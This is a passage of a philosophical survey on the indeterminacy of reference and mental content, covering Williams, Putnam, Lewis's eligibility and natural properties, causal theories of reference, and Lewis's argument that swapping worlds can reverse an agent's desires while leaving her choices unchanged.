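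Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, criticises Davidson's own version of relativity. Davidson suggests that "English" names a cluster of languages that sound alike, one for each reference scheme. In one, "Moss" refers to Moss, and in another it refers to her proxy. Williams asks what makes the name refer to Moss in the first language. It can't be anything about the speakers, since they and their behaviour are the same whichever language we say they are speaking. And if we define each language by its scheme, the scheme is trivially right for it.

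He offers two alternatives. An interpreter might treat a theory of reference as a useful instrument that doesn't have to be true. Two reference schemes can then both help us understand a speaker, just as two bedtime stories that contradict each other can both send a child to sleep. Or we can count a sentence as true if it is true on every scheme that fits. We can then call a scheme admissible if nothing that fixes reference excludes it, and a statement settled if it has the same truth value on every admissible scheme.

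### What it costs to accept

Almost everyone finds it incredible that a person could hold up a red ball, prod it, say "that red ball", and be no more clearly referring to the ball than to the Taj Mahal. Williams counts this against the claim that reference is indeterminate, but thinks a good enough theory could outweigh it. The 2012 paper offers a reason to give this objection little weight. Physicists introduced atoms to explain heat and then found that atoms also explained the jittering of pollen grains in water. Reference, by contrast, helps to explain the truth conditions of sentences but doesn't seem to explain anything else, so we could change our minds about it without changing the rest of our theory of the world.

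In his thesis, Williams looks for places where people might need definite reference, one of which is in understanding a language. Someone who thinks "livid" means flushed, when it means pale, might say "Billy was livid" of a red-faced man. To explain why her choice of words was rational, we have to mention what she believes they mean. A belief about the whole sentence would be enough here. But suppose she is explaining a seating plan, and points at the chairs one by one while saying "the boss", "Billy", and so on. If she has the wrong name for the chairperson, she seems to have a false belief about what "Billy" refers to.

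A critic could answer that she is uttering a shortened form of a sentence such as "Billy sits here". The philosopher Robert Stainton disagrees, because people can begin a conversation at a market stall with "Five red apples, please", when no earlier remark lets the listener fill in the rest.

If understanding involves beliefs about reference, and there is no fact about what "Billy" refers to, there seems to be no fact about whether those beliefs are correct. A speaker who accepts inscrutability would have to think, "'Billy' refers to Billy, and there is no fact about whether it does." Williams replies by supposing that beliefs are sentences in a language of thought, and that the reference of its words is inscrutable too. On each admissible scheme, the mental name "Billy" might refer to whatever the spoken name refers to, just as "Cicero" and "Tully" always refer to the same thing. The belief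 that "Billy" refers to Billy is then true on every scheme. This reply depends on a contested picture of the mind, and Williams claims only that the objection isn't decisive.

Williams thinks inference is a more serious problem. "It is noon, therefore it is noon" has a valid form, but someone who pauses for an hour in the middle can begin with a truth and end with a falsehood. He concludes that reasoning is in good order only if the reasoner can assume that the words haven't changed reference along the way. But the permutation argument also allows schemes on which "London" refers to London in the premise and Paris in the conclusion. If those schemes are admissible, nobody's reasoning definitely meets his condition.

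This may be more than good reasoning requires. When the word "noon" leads us into error, the truth condition of the sentence has changed. But when "London" switches to referring to Paris on one of these odd schemes, "London is foggy" keeps its truth condition. So inferring "London is foggy" from "London is foggy" never leads from truth to falsehood on any admissible scheme. Stable reference is one way to guarantee this, but stable truth conditions are enough.

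### "This agent values rabbits"

The agent from earlier cares only about how many rabbits there are. A reporter says of her in English, "This agent values rabbits," meaning that she ranks worlds by how many rabbits they contain.

Suppose we interpret the agent's words by a different admissible scheme and leave the reporter's English unchanged. His report, "This agent values rabbits", is still true because it describes her value function, which is the same on every scheme, and doesn't mention her words. Now suppose we reinterpret his language too, changing what "rabbit", "contains" and all his other words refer to together. The invariance proof applies to his report as it does to any other English sentence, so its truth value is again unchanged. The truth of the report therefore doesn't depend on which admissible scheme we choose for either language.

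The reporter then adds, "Her word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits, not to their cosmic complements." If we take his English at face value, this claim is true on one admissible scheme for her language and false on another.

| The reporter's statement | If her word is true of rabbits | If her word is true of their complements |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers worlds with more rabbits | True | True |
| She prefers worlds with more rabbit complements | True | True |
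| Her word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, not to their complements | True | False |

So the statement about her preference is settled, but the statement about her word is not. The middle row shows how little the statement about her preference excludes. Each rabbit has exactly one cosmic complement, so the worlds with more rabbits are the worlds with more rabbit complements (leaving aside a world that contains one rabbit and nothing else). If valuing rabbits rather than their complements means ranking worlds differently, then neither she nor anyone else does it. If it means something more, the difference has to lie outside her ranking, perhaps in what caused her to have the word or in how natural a kind rabbits are.

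The reporter's statement about her word is true if his own scheme varies with hers, because his "rabbits" then stands for whatever her "rabbit" stands for. This is also why "My word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" seems impossible to deny. But matching the schemes guarantees only that the two words match, not that her word definitely applies to any animal. Some admissible scheme swaps Moss with the gate, for example, and on that scheme the word is true of the gate and not of Moss. Williams notices the same result for vague words, where nobody is definitely bald if every relabelled scheme is admissible.

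He does find a sense in which a thought can be about one thing and not another on every scheme. As a first approximation, a proposition is about an object if the object exists in every world where the proposition is true. Suppose the keeper wishes for Moss to live through the night. Moss exists in every world where that happens, but the dog Rex doesn't, because in some of those worlds he was never born. So her wish is about Moss, not Rex, even on a scheme where "Moss" refers to Rex.

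The definition is too broad in other cases. The set whose only member is Moss exists wherever Moss does, so by this definition the wish is also about that set. If numbers exist in every world, every wish is also about them. Moss's surface presumably exists whenever she does, so the definition separates her from the dog but not from her surface. Surfaces were also among the few proxies that Nimtz couldn't exclude. Williams hopes that someone can refine the definition in a principled way, though he sees difficulties.

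## Causes and natural properties as what fixes reference

The argument for the inscrutability of reference works only if nothing but the use of whole sentences could settle what a word refers to. Many philosophers think something else does. Causal theorists appeal to the causal links between words and things. David Lewis appealed to the things themselves, because he thought some were better suited to being referred to than others. If either proposal works, it is a fact that the keeper's word "Moss" refers to a rabbit, even though none of her choices could reveal it.

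### Rabbits as causes

Jerry Fodor predicts, in a passage quoted in Williams's *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), that the physicists' final list of the basic properties of things will include charge but not aboutness. If aboutness is real, he concludes, it must be "really something else". Causal theorists take it to be a causal relation between words and things. Hartry Field proposed a theory of this sort in 1972. Lewis later invented an opponent called "Strawman" who, as Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality*, resembles Field, Fodor and Michael Devitt. These theorists reverse Quine's order of explanation by first saying what links "Moss" to Moss and "is asleep" to sleepers, then working out from this when "Moss is asleep" is true.

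A causal theory easily excludes some proxies, such as the number 7, because rabbits cause people to say "rabbit" and the number 7 doesn't cause anyone to say anything. The cosmic complement of Moss does play a causal role, since it includes the sun that lights her and the farmer who speaks. But the complement of Rex includes the same sun and the same farmer, and when Rex walks past, the farmer says "dog". The two complements differ only in which animal they leave out, so the animal explains his choice of word.

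Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives a general reason not to count some properties as causes. When butter melts on a hot skillet, fast-moving molecules melt it. Someone might claim that there was another cause, the skillet's containing whatever plays the role of heat. Molecular motion plays that role in the actual world, but something else does in other possible worlds. Lewis denies that there is any such extra event, because the property is too much of a mixture and whether the skillet has it depends on what goes on elsewhere in the world. The property of being everything except a rabbit looks no better as a cause. But a causal theorist who gives this reason already relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural properties, which is why Lewis says that if the missing constraint is causal, his case for natural properties is made.

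Rabbit stages and undetached parts are harder to exclude. Light reaches the farmer's eyes from the side of Moss that faces him, during a brief stage of her life. If Moss caused him to speak, so did that side and that stage. The causal theorist can point out that he sees her left side on Monday and her right side on Tuesday, and that only the whole animal was there both times. This helps with the name "Moss" but not with "gavagai", because on the stage reading the word is true of every rabbit stage, including the ones that caused him to speak on Monday and Tuesday. Williams accepts that a causal theory can answer the permutation argument, but thinks Quine's argument about rabbits and their parts arguably still threatens reference.

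Defenders of causal theories call this the qua problem. One solution is to require that the farmer think of the cause as an animal. But then reference depends partly on a description, and we can ask what makes his word or thought "animal" true of animals and not of animal stages.

Causal theories can still settle cases that use leaves open. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, discusses Field's example of Newton's word "mass". Newton's use of the word fits both the mass a body has at rest and the larger quantity that also counts its energy of motion, so Field concluded that it had no definite reference. But if only rest mass enters into causal relations, a causal theorist can say that Newton was talking about rest mass. Causal theories are much weaker on words like "very", "not" and "seven", which don't name anything that could cause people to speak. Williams complains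 that many accounts of language cover little beyond the names of people we know and words for the everyday objects around us.

### "More theory"

Putnam's reply to any proposal of this kind is that it is just more theory, and needs interpreting like the rest. Suppose a causal theorist says that a word refers only to things that cause people to use it. A permutation reinterprets the word "cause" in that claim along with the other words, so that "causes" is true of Moss's complement and the farmer's remark. The claim then comes out true on the permuted scheme too, so it does not rule that scheme out.

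Lewis reconstructs the argument behind this reply. Suppose an interpretation of our language is correct whenever it makes true the total theory we would hold at the end of inquiry, a view Lewis calls global descriptivism. Almost any consistent theory is then true on some interpretation, provided the world contains enough things. If we try to stipulate a further constraint, we do it in language or thought, which is itself open to reinterpretation until the constraint is in place. The stipulation therefore only adds to the theory and leaves reference no more fixed than before.

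Lewis accepts that we can't fix what our words refer to by adding to our theory, but he rejects Putnam's assumption that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". He thinks our words obviously have fairly definite meanings, so there must be some constraint that nobody stipulated. As Sider explains in *Dasgupta's Detonation* (2022), Lewis proposes that an interpretation must meet this constraint to be correct, whether or not anyone has written the constraint down. He doesn't propose adding a sentence about correct interpretations to our theory and then looking for interpretations that make it true.

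A causal theorist can say the same. If causes fix reference, Moss herself has to cause the farmer's remarks. It isn't enough for the sentence "Moss causes the farmer's remarks" to be true on some scheme. Reinterpreting "causes" changes what the sentence is about but not what causes what. So Putnam's reply fails against causal theories too, though it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that stating a theory of reference makes it true.

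*A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* argues that Lewis grants Putnam too much, because global descriptivism, on its only reasonable reading, doesn't imply that an ideal theory must be true.

However, Lewis doesn't use his answer to defend a causal theory. He suspects that causes matter to reference only because speakers think of things in causal terms, for example as whatever they are seeing or whatever lies behind the name they picked up. In his later paper *Putnam's Paradox*, the descriptions that introduce a term may also mention causal acquaintance. Causes then enter as part of the speaker's theory, where Putnam's reply applies. Lewis therefore looks for his constraint in the thing referred to.

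### Natural properties and eligible referents

For Lewis, any class of things is a property, however random its members, and the class may include merely possible things. Almost all properties are therefore useless for describing the world. A few are natural, meaning that things that share them resemble one another and have causal powers because of them. Physicists discover the perfectly natural ones, such as charge, and other properties are natural to some lesser degree. Lewis holds that the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is as the referent of a word. The word "grue", for example, applies to green things first examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Lewis thinks we can refer to grueness, and does so himself, but he holds that an interpretation that assigns grueness to a word is worse, other things being equal, than one that assigns blueness.

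Ordinary objects differ in eligibility too. Lewis compares Bruce, a cat, with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and the chemical elements change abruptly at Bruce's edges but hardly change at the chunk's. Bruce is also a centre of causal activity, unlike the chunk. So "Bruce" is far more likely to refer to the cat.

The edge test doesn't exclude a rabbit's cosmic complement, because the complement of Moss stops exactly where Moss begins. To exclude it, we need Lewis's other measure, the length of a property's shortest definition in perfectly natural terms.

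Williams traces this measure to Lewis's account of the laws of nature, which takes the laws to be whatever the best theory entails. Suppose a rival to a complete theory of physics adds an idle law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. Both theories fit every actual event equally well, but the original is better because it is simpler. A defender of the rival could invent a predicate P that means "is such that the rival theory holds", and then state the whole theory as "Something is P". To prevent this, Lewis compares theories only after writing them out in perfectly natural predicates. Williams applies the same standard to theories of what words refer to. The correct one is the simplest that fits the evidence about sentences, with its length measured in perfectly natural terms.

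The later paper suggests measuring length by counting connectives such as "and". The property of having positive charge and a mass of one kilogram then has a length of 1, if charge and mass are perfectly natural. We can try this on three predicates with invented lengths and a scheme that replaces everything with its complement.

| Predicate | Ordinary scheme | Complement scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "is a rabbit" | 500 | at least 501 |
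| "is a dog" | 520 | at least 521 |
| "is asleep" | 300 | at least 301 |
| Total | 1,320 | at least 1,323 |

Each definition gets longer because the only way we know to define the new extension is to define the old one and add something like "and x is everything except that". Both schemes give every sentence the same truth condition, so even a difference of three in length is enough to decide between them. A scheme that swaps London with Everest is rejected for the same reason.

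Rabbits and rabbit stages are much harder to rank. The edge test favours rabbits, because a one-second stage begins and ends at moments when nothing in the animal changes abruptly. Moss's front half does badly for a similar reason, though her ear does somewhat better. Comparing the lengths of definitions helps less, because both readings need a clause specifying which slices make up one life. The clause goes into the definition of "rabbit" on the rabbit reading and of "the same as" on the stage reading. Whether the stage reading makes the definitions shorter overall depends on how many other words for animals and objects need such a clause, and on whether one clause can serve them all. Nobody has worked this out, or has a definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles to start from.

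### Words that refer to numbers

Williams points out that eligibility may fail to rule out even permutations. We know of no definition of the permuted extensions as short as the ordinary one, but there might be one. In the arithmetic of complex numbers, for example, we can exchange *i* and −*i* throughout and every equation stays true, and neither number is easier to define. If the universe repeated itself, so that everything had a distant twin, we could try exchanging each thing with its twin. Williams thinks eligibility can often handle such cases. For instance, "the person speaking" is slightly shorter than "the twin of the person speaking", so "I" refers to the speaker. He also thinks we could accept a little indeterminacy in mathematics.

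His main objection uses an interpretation built without starting from the ordinary one. The logician Leon Henkin proved that every consistent first-order theory has a model, an interpretation that makes all of it true, and his proof shows how to build one. For example, a theory might have just two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We add the name "Fido" for something that is a dog and "Betsy" for something that isn't. If "Fido" refers to 0, "Betsy" refers to 1, and "is a dog" is true only of 0, then both sentences are true, and they are about numbers.

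Williams applies this to the total theory of a community like ours, meaning all its platitudes. He assumes that the platitudes are compatible with the world containing only a finite number of things, *n*. The construction then interprets the theory as being about the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. Since each predicate is true of finitely many numbers, we can list those numbers. The complete list is enormous, but it has a fixed length and doesn't depend on what the world is made of.

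Whether the ordinary interpretation is preferred depends on how many layers of particles lie beneath quarks. In a world exactly like ours from the quarks up, quarks might consist of smaller particles, and those of smaller ones still. For Lewis, only properties at the bottom level are perfectly natural, so each extra layer lengthens the definition of "rabbit". Suppose the list of numbers takes 1,000 million connectives, the ordinary interpretation takes 900 million in our world, and each new layer adds 50 million. With three extra layers, the ordinary interpretation takes 1,050 million, so the list of numbers becomes the preferred interpretation.

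People in that world behave just as we do, yet their names for one another refer to numbers. Reference there is definite but absurd, which Williams thinks is even worse than its being indeterminate. The difference also comes entirely from particles too small to affect anything they say. We have no reason to be confident that our own world isn't one of these "Pythagorean" worlds, since nobody knows either of the two lengths.

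This is a strong objection to global descriptivism, on which an interpretation only has to make the platitudes true. The objection is weaker if an interpretation also has to give each sentence its truth condition. If "Moss" refers to 3 and "is in her hutch" is true of 3 and 8, the sentence "Moss is in her hutch" is true wherever Moss is. We could make the list vary from world to world with the rabbit's position, but then we would have to describe that position, and the list would no longer be independent of what the world is like. Williams says he hasn't shown that his objection affects Lewis's other account of language, which starts from conventions about when to utter whole sentences.

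Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends that account with an example. O'Leary says, "The beer is in the fridge," and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. If the sentence expressed a fact about numbers, it would give him no reason to go. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might be Daniels's reply in some complicated sign language. Weatherson answers with a case where the response took more effort. He left Lower Manhattan with an infant when the mayor of New York announced an evacuation ahead of a hurricane, and nobody would do that just to make a remark about arithmetic.

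The reply works because the numerical interpretation changes what whole sentences mean. A permuted scheme keeps those meanings the same, so Daniels has the same reason to walk to the fridge even if "beer" refers to the complement of the beer. Weatherson's story therefore rules out numbers but doesn't help us choose between beer and its complement.

In a 2011 paper, Williams also considers several ways a defender of eligibility could change the measure. We might allow that some large-scale properties, such as biological ones, are perfectly natural. Definitions would then be shorter, but we would have revised our picture of what is fundamental to solve a problem about words. We might instead take it as basic that some properties are more natural than others, without measuring definitions. But an interpreter has to rank whole schemes. Suppose scheme A gives "rock" the most natural extension,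 followed by B and then C. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no best scheme.

The remaining option is to measure length in English, which would make our own vocabulary the standard for everybody. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the proposal wrongly shifts the reference of "vert" towards our green. It also looks arbitrary to build a theory of reference on an English dictionary. Williams thinks the arbitrariness matters only if reference explains something. He thinks an arbitrary standard might still be an option on an intermediate view, where truth conditions have an important explanatory role and reference doesn't. But such a standard would not make "rabbit" refer to rabbits in any sense that should trouble Quine.

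### Rival standards

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, asks why we shouldn't stipulate that words have the second-most natural meanings available, or the least natural, instead of the most natural.

Sider discusses a more systematic version, which he connects with an argument by Shamik Dasgupta. Lewis could say that reference simply is a relation that favours natural properties. But we can define "shmatural" properties, which stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and a relation of "shmeference", which favours shmatural properties just as reference favours natural ones. The word "rabbit" then refers to rabbits and shmefers to something gerrymandered. If the two relations are equally available, it seems arbitrary to care about one rather than the other.

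Sider's answer depends on an account of what makes a question objective. Suppose English speakers use "martini" for any cocktail in a V-shaped glass. An apple cocktail in such a glass is then a martini, but this hardly seems objective, since we could easily have used the word more strictly. Suppose instead that there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and call all lithium except that atom "lithium-minus". If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, "There is lithium on Mars" would have been false. That doesn't make the presence of lithium a matter of choice, because lithium-minus is a far less natural property. So a statement fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under another meaning that could do the same job in the language and is at least as natural.

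Sider uses this account to defend the claim that scientists ought to look for laws stated in natural terms, but it also applies to reference. Shmeference exists, but it is much less natural than reference, so its existence doesn't make facts about reference arbitrary. Anyone who doubts that naturalness matters can object that this answer assumes it does. Sider expects this objection and says that a believer in natural properties has to be able to resist the challenge but doesn't have to convert the challenger. That is a fair defence, but Quine can still say that he was never given a reason to accept the standard.

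A different worry is that eligibility could give people's words meanings they know nothing about. Schwarz imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Members of the administration form a much more natural class by themselves. If naturalness outweighed use here, "poiu" would mean only them, without anybody realising it. Schwarz thinks a community can't be mistaken in this way about a word its members all use knowingly.

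### Whether Lewis held this view of words

Schwarz denies that Lewis ever believed in eligibility as a theory of what words mean. On Lewis's own account, the conventions of a language concern when to utter whole sentences, and no convention links "London" to London. A grammar assigns something to each word only to produce the right truth conditions, and Lewis wrote that these semantic values "may be anything, so long as their job gets done". As Schwarz reads *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis was defending a position on Putnam's terms. Lewis says there that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires and then turn to language, and a footnote refers the reader to *New Work* for that version of the problem. Lewis also liked to argue for views he didn't hold, and once criticized one of his own theories in an article published under the name Bruce LeCatt.

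Stalnaker, by contrast, thinks Lewis develops and defends a version of global descriptivism in these papers. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride claim to have "decisive evidence" that Lewis accepted the view, but Schwarz, replying to them in *Lewis on magnetism*, remains unconvinced.

Weatherson thinks naturalness affects what words mean, but only by affecting what it is reasonable to believe. A speaker who has seen many green emeralds says, "All emeralds are green." Her evidence makes it reasonable for her to believe that they are green but not that they are grue, so we shouldn't interpret her as sincerely saying that they are grue. On this view, "use plus naturalness" is a useful rule for working out what a predicate means in a language we mostly understand, but it isn't a theory of meaning. The naturalness involved also can't be the kind physicists discover, because things in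 worlds where all emeralds are green don't resemble one another any more than things in worlds where all emeralds are grue.

Williams sees more continuity in Lewis's work. In 1975 Lewis wrote that he knew no way of making objective sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that gives every sentence the same truth condition. He thought the choice depended on our ways of judging grammars. On Williams's reading, the natural properties that Lewis adopted in 1983 gave him an objective measure of simplicity, and with it an objective answer to which grammar a population uses.

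If Schwarz is right, Lewis was closer to Quine about words than his reply to Putnam suggests. Schwarz thinks leaving the semantic values of words unsettled would do little harm. Conventions for whole sentences can ensure, without natural properties, that "It's raining" is definitely about the weather and not about numbers.

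## Swapping whole worlds: when what is wanted changes

Conventions about whole sentences depend on what speakers believe and want. People say "It's raining" only when it's raining because they expect this of one another and want to do the same. If nothing settled what they believe and want, nothing would settle what their sentences mean. Lewis sets language aside in the last pages of *New Work for a Theory of Universals* and asks what gives beliefs and desires their content.

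Lewis's argument raises doubts about what an agent wants, as well as about reference. Relabelling objects does not change the keeper's value function, because every world keeps the value it had. Lewis moves the values from one world to another, so the agent wants something different but makes all the same choices.

The argument tests interpretationism, the view that an agent's beliefs and desires are those that the best interpretation assigns to her. Interpretationists can't define the best interpretation as the one that gets her beliefs and desires right, since that would be circular. They might instead define it as the one that makes sense of what she does, given what she perceives. Lewis shows that far too many interpretations meet this condition.

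### The cruel sanctuary

In Lewis's simplified model, an interpretation consists of a value function V and a credence function C, which gives the agent's credences before she receives any evidence. When she receives evidence, she conditionalises on it by dropping the worlds it rules out and scaling up her credences in the others proportionally until they add up to 1. An interpretation fits her if, whatever evidence she received, she would then do something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative. So the test covers what she would do in other situations as well as what she actually does.

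Two worlds are equivalent here if they are alike in all the evidence the agent gets and everything she does. Lewis observes that fit depends only on each equivalence class's total credence and its credence-weighted average value. So swapping both the credences and the values of two equivalent worlds leaves the fit unchanged.

Suppose the keeper is thinking of sending £50 to a rabbit sanctuary at the other end of the country. If she does, she will get a thank-you letter and hear nothing more. The letter will be the same whether the sanctuary feeds its rabbits or starves them. Before she decides, her credence that she will donate is 0.5, and keeping the money has an expected value of 4.

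| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| She donates and the rabbits thrive | credence 0.4, value 10 | credence 0.1, value −10 |
| She donates and the rabbits starve | credence 0.1, value −10 | credence 0.4, value 10 |
| Total credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of donating | 6 | 6 |

The expected value in the ordinary column is (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × −10) / 0.5 = 6, and the other column also gives 6 because it adds the same products in the opposite order. She posts the cheque on either interpretation. On the ordinary one she hopes the rabbits will thrive, while on the swapped one she hopes they will starve, and on both she thinks that what she hopes for will probably happen.

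She might pay an inspector, and stop donating if he reports starving rabbits. Kindness would explain this, but so can the swapped interpretation. On that interpretation, she believes that inspectors get everything backwards, so when she hears of starving rabbits she concludes that they are thriving and stops donating in disgust. If she visits the sanctuary and sees the rabbits eating, both interpretations must agree that she believes those rabbits are eating at that hour. But on the swapped interpretation she could still believe, and hope, that the staff take the food away when she leaves.

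Asking her doesn't help, because her remark that she hopes the rabbits are well is one more thing she does, and the swapped interpretation fits everything she does. We can't yet appeal to what the remark means, because Lewis interprets a person's language only after working out her beliefs and desires.

Relabelling objects cannot reverse her wish. "She prefers worlds where the sanctuary's rabbits thrive" stays true however we relabel objects, but is false on the interpretation that swaps worlds. If fit were all that made an interpretation correct, there would be no fact about whether she wishes the rabbits well. That is far harder to believe than the claim that there is no fact about what "rabbit" refers to.

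Lewis notes that any decent world is equivalent to worlds where everything the agent doesn't observe is "horrendously nasty", and to counterinductive worlds, where the patterns she has observed break down wherever she isn't looking. He admits that his model leaves out a lot, including changes in basic values, limits on people's logical ability and "the causal aspect of rationalised behaviour". He conjectures that perverse interpretations would survive if the model included these, though the conjecture needs some work for the causal aspect.

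### Why only the totals count

Lewis gave his argument in a single paragraph. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, works it out in full, assuming for simplicity that there are finitely many worlds. He divides the worlds into cells, so that any two worlds in the same cell match the same pieces of evidence the agent might get and the same actions she might choose. The value of a cell is the average value of its worlds, weighted by credence.

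Now take two interpretations that agree on the credence and the value of every cell, though they may disagree wildly about the worlds inside. The expected value of an action A is:

V(A) = Σ C(c | A) × V(c)

Here c ranges over the cells that make up A, and C(c | A) is the credence of the cell divided by the credence of A. Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the cells, so the two interpretations give every action the same value.

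The interpretations also have to keep agreeing as the agent learns. Suppose she conditionalises on some evidence E. This removes every cell outside E and multiplies the credence of every world inside E by the same factor, so the interpretations agree on the new credence of each cell. Within each remaining cell, every world keeps its value and its share of the cell's credence, so the cell's value doesn't change. The interpretations therefore still agree on every cell, and the same reasoning applies to the next piece of evidence.

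Exchanging two worlds is one way to exploit this. Williams points out that an interpreter could also put all of a cell's credence on a single world, or spread it evenly over the cell and give every world the cell's value. If we treat the two sanctuary worlds as a cell, each could have credence 0.25 and value 6. The keeper then donates as before but doesn't care what happens to the rabbits.

In poor light, the keeper might become only 90% confident that the shape in the hutch is Moss. Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases gives new credences to a few alternatives and keeps the proportions within each one the same. The result is a weighted average of what she would believe if certain of each alternative, so Williams can extend the proof to this rule, provided the alternatives consist of whole cells. The proof might fail if a friend's word could directly set her credence that the world beyond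 her sight is counterinductive, because the cells would then have to separate such worlds from ordinary ones, and nobody could swap them. Williams thinks a critic would struggle to defend the claim that a friend's word can do this, because there is no settled theory of which alternatives an experience bears on.

Williams's result is compatible with the "representation theorems" of decision theory, which prove that if someone's preferences are rational and extensive enough, they more or less fix her credences and values. The theorems require preferences between arbitrary propositions, but ordinary people choose only among things they can do. Nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies, for example. Williams argues that even if God offered someone that choice, she would be choosing to give God a sign, and whether the fly died would depend on what God did next.

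### The size of the bubble

Williams uses "bubble" for the part of a world that fixes an agent's evidence and actions. For somebody in a windowless room, the bubble may be just the room. Worlds with exactly similar bubbles fall into the same cell, whatever lies outside the bubbles and even if nothing does.

Williams's example is Karl, who sees banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end to send them flying towards him. We would say that he believes the world is normal and wants to be rich in it. We could instead explain the same action by saying that he believes things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one.

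How far a bubble extends depends on what we count as evidence and action. If someone on a mountaintop sees the stars and smashes houses by starting an avalanche, her bubble includes the stars and the houses. But some philosophers think our immediate evidence consists only of patterns of colour and sound, and our immediate actions are only acts of trying. On that view, the bubble includes only the agent's own mind.

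Which of the keeper's wishes a swap can reverse depends on what counts as her evidence. Suppose she wants to find Moss alive when she opens the hutch in the morning. If seeing Moss alive is part of her evidence, worlds where she sees this and worlds where she doesn't are in different cells, so no swap within a cell can reverse the wish. If she gives Moss away and wants Moss to be happy in the new home, a swap can reverse that wish. If her evidence is only colours and textures, a swap can reverse even the wish about tomorrow morning, because a convincing dummy in the hutch would give her the same evidence.

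Williams thinks it would be astonishingly radical to accept this conclusion, since there would be no fact about whether you are thinking about distant stars or about a world that is only locally as if there were stars. One way to avoid it is to agree with the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley that nothing exists beyond minds and their ideas. On that view there are no possibilities finer than the cells, and so nothing on which the interpretations could differ. But the keeper's concern for the sanctuary's rabbits would then be about letters, reports and other experiences. Most people would rather look for something besides fit that makes an interpretation correct.

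### Announcing a tax

The proof uses evidential decision theory, which assesses an action by the credences the agent would have on learning that she had done it. Many philosophers reject this theory. Not going to the doctor may be evidence that you are well, but that is no reason to stay away, because staying away doesn't make you well. Causal decision theory deals with such cases by dividing the worlds into causal backgrounds, which are hypotheses about things the agent can't affect. It calculates the value of an action on each background, then averages these values, weighted by the agent's credence in each background.

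Williams imagines someone deciding whether to announce progressive taxation. She is almost sure that the world is uniform, or much the same outside her bubble as inside, but she gives a little credence to a world that is ordinary inside her bubble and full of hellfire outside. Williams prints 0.48 for the two larger credences, but they have to be 0.49 for the four to add up to 1 and give his totals. In the last two columns, an interpreter has moved some of the numbers.

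| World | Original credence and value | Worlds 1 and 3 swapped | Whole backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hellfire outside, she announces | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 | 0.49, 10 |
| 2. Hellfire outside, she doesn't | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 0 |
| 3. Uniform, she announces | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| 4. Uniform, she doesn't | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, −100 |

Worlds 1 and 3 form one cell, since she announces the tax and has the same evidence in both. Worlds 2 and 4 form the other. Each cell includes both causal backgrounds, since worlds 1 and 2 share the hellfire and worlds 3 and 4 are uniform.

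On evidential decision theory, announcing is worth (0.01 × −100 + 0.49 × 10) / 0.5 = 7.8. Swapping worlds 1 and 3 leaves this value unchanged, as the proof implies. On causal decision theory, announcing is also worth 0.02 × −100 + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8 before the swap. But the swap raises the credence of the hellfire background from 0.02 to 0.5, so announcing is then worth 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 10 = −45.

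| | Original | Worlds 1 and 3 swapped | Whole backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing, evidential | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Not announcing, evidential | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Announcing, causal | 7.8 | −45 | 7.8 |
| Not announcing, causal | −2 | −50 | −2 |

Even on causal decision theory, she still ought to announce the tax after worlds 1 and 3 are swapped, though announcing is now better by only 5 instead of 9.8. The answer stays the same partly because the hellfire worlds happen to have the same value whether she announces or not. Suppose she thinks hellfire after an announcement is a little worse, at −120. Before the swap, announcing has a value of 7.4 on both theories, and keeping quiet has a value of −2. After the swap, causal decision theory gives −55 for announcing and −50 for keeping quiet, so the interpreter wrongly predicts that she will say nothing.

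Williams finds it ironic that the swap fails on causal decision theory, which Lewis himself defended. Elliott (2023) remarks in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's account of the mind, that the difference between the two theories "shouldn't much matter" to the discussion. It does matter to the swap Lewis described, but Williams has a repair that preserves Lewis's conclusion.

The repair is to swap whole causal backgrounds. The hellfire background gets all the uniform background's numbers, and vice versa, with each world swapped with the one in the other background where she makes the same choice, as the last column of the table shows. Causal decision theory now multiplies and adds the same figures in a different order, so every action has its original value. The method works as long as each cell overlaps both backgrounds, and bubble worlds are designed to be compatible with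 any evidence and any action.

On this interpretation, she is 98% certain that hellfire rages outside her neighbourhood, and she would like progressive taxation there. The interpreter has to make a similar swap in the sanctuary example. Sending a cheque doesn't affect whether the sanctuary is kind, so on causal decision theory he also has to swap the worlds where the keeper keeps her money. He can do that, and on the resulting interpretation she still wants the rabbits to starve.

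### Desires that make no sense

Lewis concludes that we need principles of charity as well as fit. These favour interpretations on which a person has the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived her life, including mistaken beliefs if she has lived among deceptions. Under these principles, we presume that people expect emeralds to be green, not grue, and that they want long lives, rather than long lives unless they were born on a Monday, in which case lives lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis uses natural properties here because the strange alternatives are gerrymandered.

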